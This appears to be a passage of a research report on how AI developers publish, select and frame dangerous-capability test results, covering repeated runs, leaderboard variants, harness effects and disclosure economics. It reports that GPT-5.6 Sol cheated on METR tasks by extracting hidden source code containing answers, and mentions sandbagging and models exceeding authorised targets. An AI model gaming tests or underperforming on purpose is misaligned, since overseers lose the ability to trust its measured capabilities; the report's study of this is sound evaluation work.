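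American companies have had similar delays. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Reed and colleagues graded a version of the card dated 27 June, about three months after the model's release.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without any model report. Researchers at competing companies criticised this, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who also runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had in fact run dangerous capability evaluations. No results accompanied his statement. At that point, an auditor would have listed Grok 4 as a model without published tests, and a reader could easily have taken this to mean that there were none. If Hendrycks was right, the tests existed and only the results were missing.

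xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the launch, which included results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. It later published one for Grok 4 Fast as well. So criticism may have had some effect, although xAI might have planned to publish the card anyway.

A six-week delay does the most harm when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. McCaslin and colleagues point out that reporting is especially important for these releases because the decision is often irreversible. If a late report shows that a model with closed weights is dangerous, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it, but if the weights are open, the developer can only warn people about the copies already in circulation.

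### What share of the testing is public?

The SemiAnalysis figure of 3.6% is the share of Chinese developers' released models that have a published safety test result. It is easy to misread as the share of their safety testing that they publish. Calculating the share of tested models with a published result would mean dividing the 31 models that have one by the number of models tested, which nobody outside the companies knows.

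Developers tested at least 31 of the 857 models, because 31 have published results, and they may have tested all 857. If they tested only the 31, they published a result for every model they tested. If they tested 310, they published results for 10% of them, and if they tested all 857, for 3.6%. The count is consistent with all of these possibilities, so developers published results for at least 3.6% of the models they tested, assuming that the researchers found everything that was public, and possibly for all of them. Arab 48 reports that the firm said finding no result did not prove that a developer had run no test.

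If the developers tested only 31 models, not even they know what the other 826 can do. If they tested all of them, they could quickly publish the results in response to a law or customer demand.

The share of individual results that developers publish is even less certain. SemiAnalysis counted a model as covered if it had one qualifying result, however many tests the developer had run. Reed and colleagues looked at every chemical and biological benchmark in each report, but could not know how many others the companies had run. The best available evidence about unpublished results is still the rough comparison between the scores METR received for Mythos 5.1 and those on the public card. That comparison was possible because Anthropic gave METR access, and it exists for only that model.

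None of these audits can detect whether a developer chose which tests to publish based on their results. Suppose two companies each start ten tests and publish six. One leaves out the four it did not finish in time, and the other leaves out the four with the most alarming results. If the six published tests are equally well described, both companies get the same grade.

### Models that never leave the company

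All of these counts start from a released model or a published report, so they miss models that a company uses only internally. A developer can use a new model for its own programming and research before the model is ready for customers, and may never release it. Such a model can still be dangerous if someone steals it, if an employee misuses it or if it takes harmful actions while working on the company's own systems. An internal version may also have fewer safeguards than a public one.

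Companies sometimes publish findings about these models voluntarily. OpenAI announced in August 2026, before it released Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for the model. But when a developer publishes a report only at launch, outsiders learn nothing about the months when its staff were already using the model, and if it cancels the launch, they may never get a report.

California's Senate Bill 53 partly fills this gap. Besides setting publication requirements, it makes large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so state officials may know about the risks of a model that does not appear in any public count.

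## How much can choosing among repeated runs change a score?

A language model that takes the same test ten times will usually get ten different scores. The average of the ten is a fair estimate of how well it does in that setting. Publishing only the highest score overstates the model's ability, and publishing only the lowest understates it, because each partly reflects luck. The size of the distortion depends on how much the scores vary and how many there are to choose from.

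### The best and worst of several scores

A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will average 50 points over many runs, but its scores on single runs will vary with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 points. About seven runs in ten will score between 45 and 55.

These scores closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so statisticians can calculate how far above the average the highest of several runs is expected to lie. For ten runs, the expected distance is 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points on this test. The lowest of the ten lies, on average, equally far below.

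| Number of runs | Expected distance of the best from the average, in standard deviations | Expected best score | Expected worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3 | 40.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The first few extra runs make the most difference. Going from one run to ten raises the expected best score by almost 8 points, but going from ten to 100 adds only about 5 more. A reader who knows that a developer published the best of "about ten or twenty" runs can therefore correct for the selection fairly well.

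Scores vary less on a longer test. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 percentage points, and the best of ten runs is about 2.4 points above the average. Scores also vary less if the model answers consistently. The 5-point figure assumes that the model is equally unsure about every question. A model that always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong will score 50 every time, so choosing the best run doesn't raise its score. Real models fall between these two cases, so the table shows the most that luck is likely to add.

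On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to look safe would choose the lowest score. Suppose it considers a score of 50 or more concerning, and the model's true average is 55. A single run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50, but the chance that at least one of ten runs does is about 76%.

### When no run succeeds

Many tests of dangerous capabilities consist of a long task that the model either completes or fails. If a model fails all 20 runs, its success rate may still be above zero, because a model that succeeds occasionally can easily fail 20 times in a row.

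If the true success rate is p, the probability of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 14% and is smaller for any higher p, so 14% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound, here 15%. By this rule, a developer needs about 300 runs without a success to lower the bound to 1%.

The bound is valid only if the 20 published runs are the only ones, or if the developer did not choose them for their result. Suppose the model's true success rate is 15%, just above the bound. A batch of 20 runs has a 3.9% chance of showing no success. But if the developer runs ten batches, the chance that at least one shows no success is 1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰, or about 33%. A reader shown only that batch would wrongly conclude that the success rate was below 14%. All ten batches would contain about 30 successes in 200 runs, which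 would clearly show that the model can do the task.

| True success rate | Chance that one batch of 20 shows no success | Chance that at least one of ten batches shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 73% |
| 15% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3% |

Hiding batches conceals weak capabilities much better than strong ones. A developer with ten batches could almost always make a 5% success rate look like zero, but could rarely do so with a 25% success rate. At true rates of 5% and 10%, the reader's upper bound of 14% is still correct, though the reader may well assume the true rate is close to zero.

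Readers can correct the 95% upper bound if they know how many batches the developer ran, even without seeing the unpublished ones. The bound rises from 14% to 23% if the published batch is the most reassuring of ten, and to about 32% if it is the most reassuring of 100. This correction assumes that every batch used the same model and test setting.

Developers can select batches in this way without meaning to deceive anyone. If their staff suspect a scoring fault and rerun the test whenever a batch contains successes, but never when it contains none, the published results will make the models look too safe. Preregistration, in which a developer commits to the number of runs before testing, would prevent this.

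### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of developers choosing among scores involves Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by how much people like their answers and is not a safety test. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

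In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model under code names. The developers saw how each version scored, but the public ranking listed only the one they released.

To count these hidden entries, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found 16 more from Meta in a separate ranking for questions about images. Models can be wrong about who made them, and Meta was preparing to release its Llama 4 models during those months, so the figures are not a reliable comparison of the companies' usual habits.

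According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Meta also entered a different version from the one it released for download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had customised the entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

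Outsiders have never seen the scores of Meta's other variants, so the researchers could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. They tried the method themselves. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

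The paper also simulates the gain from testing more variants. The simulation gave the variants true scores scattered around 1200, generated artificial votes and recorded the best score. The main text and appendix put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper puts it at about 100 points for only ten. These figures can't both be right, because the expected gain grows with the number of variants.

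Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab. Cohere competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI, and has its own models in the ranking. The study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models was appearing in fewer comparisons than its competitors' models. The paper discloses all this. The connection is a good reason to be careful with the authors' judgments about fairness, such as their claim that the operators favoured a few large companies. It matters less for the finding about hidden variants, because the operators did not deny that developers could test several and release one.

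### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

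They also objected that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on how widely the researchers chose to scatter the variants, and did not come from Arena data. They estimated a gain of about 11 points for a developer that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and argued that even this gain would fade as new votes came in after release.

The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Singh and colleagues calculate that, for identical variants, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 18 points, but their formula is accurate only for very large numbers of variants. The exact expected maximum for 50 draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points. A 14-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, a small advantage that can still move a model up several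 places near the top of a crowded ranking.

LMArena also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya Vision 8B overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise. This doesn't count against the experiment, because the copies were identical and noise alone put four competitors between them. The intervals for the two variants of the larger model barely overlapped, which suggests that voters really preferred one of them.

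Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argued that the main problem was that developers could enter dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. He thought the operators' first replies avoided this problem by stressing that they published only the score of the model a developer released. He wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

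### Luck or a better model?

When the variants really differ, choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. With 3,000 votes each, the top variant will score about 47 points above the average one, with about 43 points from a real advantage and about 4 from luck. If the developer releases that variant and visitors cast thousands of new votes, its score will settle about 4 points lower.

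Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as selection bias, and point out that it does not disappear no matter how many votes a model gets. LMArena answers that helping developers find their best model is good. The Decoder quotes its operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

LMArena is right that the 43 points are real for a user who wants to know which released model voters like most. But the score is a poor guide to which company generally builds better models if one company chose from 50 variants and another entered only one. The chosen variant may also be better only at pleasing Arena voters. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased its win rate against a Meta model from 23.5% to 49.9% on prompts taken from Arena,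 but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, had decided the wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far a model would climb in the Arena ranking, but it shows that a gain on one kind of test doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

The changes that followed mainly address lucky scores. The rules LMArena (2025) published in September explicitly allow every developer to test several variants before release. On 18 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had first tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes after its release. A developer can also get a score listed shortly before the official release, but under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven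 LLM Evaluation* (2026) it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Neither rule appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy. Arena still gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately and then removes the models. New votes correct the score of the released model, but the public still cannot see how many unreleased models it beat.

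The difference between luck and real variation is just as important for a low score on a dangerous capability test. Suppose a developer publishes the lowest of ten scores. If all ten came from the same snapshot of the model, the low score is only luck, and a new test would probably give a higher one. If they came from ten different snapshots and the developer releases the lowest-scoring one, much of the low score may be real. If it releases a different snapshot, the score describes a model that customers will never use. Readers can't tell which case applies if the developer doesn't publish the number of runs and the name of the snapshot. The developer may also have changed the prompts or tools between runs, in which case it chose among test settings as well as runs.

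### When one success is enough

A model's luckiest run on a multiple-choice exam is useless to someone who wants to misuse the model, because they do not know which answers are right. But if a model writes 50 exploits and only one works, an attacker can try them all and find the one that does. For this kind of misuse, the useful figure is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ when the attempts are independent, as in the earlier example of the hacking tasks.

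A model that succeeds in 2% of its runs has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Even if its developer ran the test 1,000 times, counted every run and truthfully reported a 2% success rate, a reader who took 2% as a determined attacker's chance of success would greatly underestimate that chance.

Averages can also exaggerate the difference between models. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, against 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. But an attacker who gave Opus 5 five independent tries would get a working exploit 97.6% of the time, almost as often as with one try of Mythos 5.1. The true figure for Opus 5 may be lower, since the attempts probably are not fully independent, but repeated tries still reduce Mythos 5.1's advantage.

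A test with no successes is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Twenty failures in 20 runs cannot rule out a success rate of 14%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 20 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, a developer would need more than 2,800 runs with no successes. Few developers could run a long task that many times, so they need other evidence about attackers who can try many times, such as the model's failure on much easier tasks.

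The formula assumes that attackers can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, as they often can when trying to make a program open a file it shouldn't. But someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may need weeks of work and expensive materials for each attempt, and may not be able to tell which step went wrong. In that case they can make only a few attempts, so the average success rate is a better guide to the danger.

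Safeguards can also limit the number of attempts. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice a user who keeps asking for exploits and close the account. The same 2% success rate can be much more worrying for an open-weight model, because nobody monitors its users.

Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason. If a model lacks knowledge that a task requires, asking it 100 times will not help, and the formula will overstate the risk. A developer can show how far this is true by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each task. An attacker who can choose a target needs only one task that the model always completes, even if it never completes the others.

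## How much can the choice of test setting change a score?

Repeating a test many times averages out luck, but it can't remove the effect of the test setting. If a developer tests a model with poor tools, a thousand runs will give a very precise estimate of how well it does with those tools. Several reasonable settings for the same test can produce very different scores for the same model.

### One right answer or all of them

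In 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early, 350-question version of the Virology Capabilities Test. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, models had to choose a single answer from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where a model must identify every correct answer on the list. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems.

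The single-answer format may have hidden the gain, but the stricter format magnifies small differences. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model must judge all five correctly to score. If errors are independent, a model that judges 85% of statements correctly will get 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of questions right, while one that judges 81% correctly will get about 35%. A 4-point difference in accuracy on individual statements becomes a 9-point difference in the score, so the stricter format doesn't show the "true" size of the gain either.

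The comparison with human experts also depends on the format. OpenAI gives 40% as the average human score for single answers, and o3 scored about one and a half times that. In the stricter format, experts average 22.1%, and o3 scored twice that.

OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The two versions of the test also contained slightly different questions, which may account for part of the drop from 59% to 44%.

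*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also tested five models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the tests. Models did 19.6 points better with open answers on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but 9.2 points worse on the general knowledge test MMLU. A reader who knows only the multiple-choice score therefore can't assume that the open-ended score would be higher or lower. Some of the difference comes from the marking, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open ones.

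### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

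METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

A reader who saw only the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, would have thought the model was unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier. A reader who saw only the highest figure would have thought the model could complete projects that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The middle figure is hard to rely on because its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

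Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. The time horizon for honest work probably lies between the two resulting figures, so they are rough bounds. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR's usual rule may also not be the right one for judging danger. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a test environment fails the assigned task, but it also does something a hacker would want it to do.

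METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion largely on scores from other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

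### Same model, different software

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, can change its score substantially. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The games don't test a dangerous capability, but they show how large the effect of the harness can be.

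The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
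|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the highest in their columns, and they come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter scored at least 35 points higher at every level. Spending does not explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

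OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores and in selling the software with these settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

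Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's features. For judging danger, the higher score is usually more relevant, because a capable attacker will use software that works well with the model.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score. News coverage often put this figure next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over 7.8%, but the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

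### Safeguards on and off

A test with safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a test with safeguards on measures how much of that ability users can get at, including users who try to get around the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of o3, the helpful-only version, which has safeguards off, scored above 20% on questions about each of five stages of making a biological weapon. The versions intended for release consistently refused the questions on operational planning. Those refusals show that the safeguards worked on those questions, but not what the model knows.

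*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why a knowledge score and a refusal rate can't replace each other. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because the model may refuse to share what it knows. A refusal rate alone can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions in the few it answers. Scoring how harmful the answers are doesn't solve the problem, because there are no answers to score when the model refuses.

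*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, showed how the choice of test setting affects comparisons between models. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

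| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

Anyone who got past o1's safeguards would get much more chemistry knowledge than they would from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a reader who saw only the compliance rates would think the two models were equally dangerous. Someone who saw only the chemistry scores would think the same of o1 and GPT-4o.

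How much weight to give results with and without safeguards depends on how easily users can remove the safeguards. Users can retrain open-weight models, and some closed models are not much better protected. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that Google let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they liked, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. But Google had published results only with safeguards on.

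Few developers published results both with safeguards on and from versions that refused less. In their survey, Bowen and colleagues found both kinds for OpenAI's o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic had published only results from versions that refused less. Meta had published one vague sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba had published at most basic tests with safeguards on.

Things had improved only slightly by July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing helpful-only models. Its table lists no such tests for Google DeepMind or Meta, and no dangerous capability tests at all for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. None of the seven reported training a model further on the dangerous tasks, which is a stronger form of elicitation.

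Even when a developer mentions safeguards, a comparison between models can be unclear. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear from this comparison whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, some of the improvement may have come from them.

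### A floor, not a ceiling

A score from weak elicitation is normally a floor on what a model can do. If a model solves 30% of tasks with poor tools, it can solve at least about 30% with good ones, allowing for luck between runs. A model's capability is the best it can do in any setting a user could arrange, so it can't be lower than the result in one of them. OpenAI describes its o3 results as a lower bound for this reason, and says that better prompts, further training, longer runs and different software could bring out more capability.

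A test score never establishes an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has tried every setting. To argue for such a limit, a developer needs other evidence, such as results showing that increasingly strong elicitation no longer raises the score.

A score can also be too high to serve as a floor if the model cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or has seen the answers. One of OpenAI's tests asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. The median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, and of all the versions of o3 and o4-mini, only the helpful-only o3 with internet access beat it. That setting may have best revealed the model's ability, but the questions came from a published dataset, so online discussions of it may have helped the model. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI showed only results without internet access because models could look up the answers.

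Help from the testers can raise a score in the same way. OpenAI asked o3 to carry out a simulated attack on an online shop's network. The model never succeeded alone or with a rough plan, but it often did when the testers supplied part of the solution code. Its success is a minimum estimate of what an attacker could do with o3 only if the attacker already has that code.

The opposite mistake is to treat a score that shows the least a model can do as the most it can do. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* lists several cases. Meta had concluded from low scores that a model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was apparently still correct, but its tests did not support it. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a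 test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it selected cases because they were bad, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

Companies also allow different numbers of attempts, which makes their scores hard to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic reported the share of hacking challenges that its model solved at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 46% chance of solving it within 12 attempts and a 79% chance within 30, so two equally capable models would get very different scores.

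A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, creating a gap between its score and its actual capability that the developer did not choose. Willison notes that the o3 report calls this sandbagging.

### The size of the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with the best elicitation. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows what the best elicitation is. Researchers can only compare weaker settings with stronger ones, so the differences they find are lower bounds on the gap.

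*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same everyday assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and in files. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, excluding runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only about 4 to 6 points. One scaffold also gave the models different tools from the other two, so the differences don't come only from how the scaffolds organise the work.

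Programming tests give similar figures. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the software around the model changed. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% on one test, and xAI's Grok 4 went from 58.6% to between 72% and 75% on another. On the first test, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with the same software. Changing the software for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore made about twice as much difference as switching between the highest- and lowest-scoring of those six models.

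The paper collected its cases to support a position, however, and other studies have found much smaller effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a programming test with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. In Gringras's study, two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. But averages can hide large changes in both directions. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy test, while Meta's Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

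Scores also depend on how long a model may work on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute studied this by raising the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Giving models up to ten times the usual limit on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised scores by an average of 11.7 points. A much larger limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, added 11.9 points. The gains were only 0.3 and 1.3 points on two programming tests, where the usual limits are already high, and about 0.3 points on a medical test.

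The cyber results are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. The researchers gave ten models 71 hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached it, so even this high limit did not show where their ability levels off. A lower limit can make a model look as if it has levelled off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found almost no gain from extra spending for DeepSeek v4 Pro on a set of hacking tasks, but warns against concluding that the model cannot do better, because the low spending limit left little room to test this.

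In these results, the gap between test settings ranges from almost nothing to tens of points, so they do not support a standard correction such as adding ten points to every published score. The gap tends to be larger on long tasks where the model has to use tools and keep track of its progress. If a model scores 45% on a long hacking task and the threshold is 60%, the score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, because changing the software alone can add 15 points. The 15-point margin would be more reassuring if the developer had tried several kinds of software and much larger budgets and the score had barely moved.

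Allowances based on older models may also be too small for newer ones. On the harder tasks, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets. If a developer tests each new model with the same low budget, its published scores may fall further and further below what its models can do.

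## What does silence about a test tell the reader?

When a developer publishes nothing about a test, readers have to guess whether the developer never ran it, ran it and didn't bother to publish the result, or ran it and disliked the result. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do, or companies know more about their prospects than investors do. How much readers can conclude from silence depends on what they know about the developer, especially how likely it is to have a result and which results it would want to show.

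### Unravelling

Suppose every AI model has a safety score from 0 (extremely dangerous) to 100 (harmless), and all scores are equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish it at no cost. Developers only want their models to look safe.

Readers might start by assuming that an unpublished score is the average of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then publish, because its model is safer than readers assume. The remaining scores would all be below 50 and average 25. Once readers realised this, developers with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too, and the average of the remaining scores would fall to 12.5. This would continue until only the worst model was left. Readers could then learn as much from silence as from a published score of 0, even though no law requires anyone to publish.

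This is the unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made in 1981. It depends on several assumptions:

- Readers know that the developer has a result.
- The developer can prove what the result is.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers know which results the developer would like to show.
- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and developers expect them to.

Economists have mostly studied what happens when one of these assumptions is false. If publishing has a downside, for example, some developers with mediocre results will stay silent. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points on the safety scale. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent, and readers assume that a silent developer scored 10, the average of scores between 0 and 20. A developer with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing, because 20 minus the 10-point harm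 is also 10.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that a cost doesn't always have this effect. If the worst possible outcomes are bad enough, readers will think so poorly of silent companies that even a company with bad news may prefer to pay the cost and publish. Costs may also vary between companies in ways outsiders can't observe. A company with a low cost may then publish fairly bad news, while one with a high cost keeps fairly good news to itself. Consistent with this, they found that many of the profit forecasts managers had chosen to publish were worse than expected. If every company faced the same known cost, managers would have kept those forecasts to themselves.

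### When the developer may never have run the test

In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know a result exists. Without that assumption, a company with bad news can pretend to have no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the idea further in 1988.

Suppose developers test only 75% of models, and the safety scores are spread evenly as before. Readers can't tell an untested model from one with a hidden score. The untested models would average 50 if tested, which raises the average of all models without published scores, so unravelling stops at a score of 33. At that point, a quarter of all models have no published score because nobody tested them, and another quarter because they scored below 33. The second group averages about 17, so the two groups together average 33. A developer whose model scores exactly 33 therefore does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

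If a share q of models goes untested, the cut-off on this scale is 100 × √q / (1 + √q) under Jung and Kwon's equation. It is 18 with 5% untested and 9 with 1% untested. Even a small doubt about whether a test took place therefore lets developers hide many bad results.

The same reasoning works for a simple question such as whether a model is dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and a test always gives the right answer. Developers test 70% of the models and publish every safe result but no dangerous ones.

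| | Tested and published | Tested and not published | Not tested | Total silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (20) | 0 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Safe (80) | 56 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

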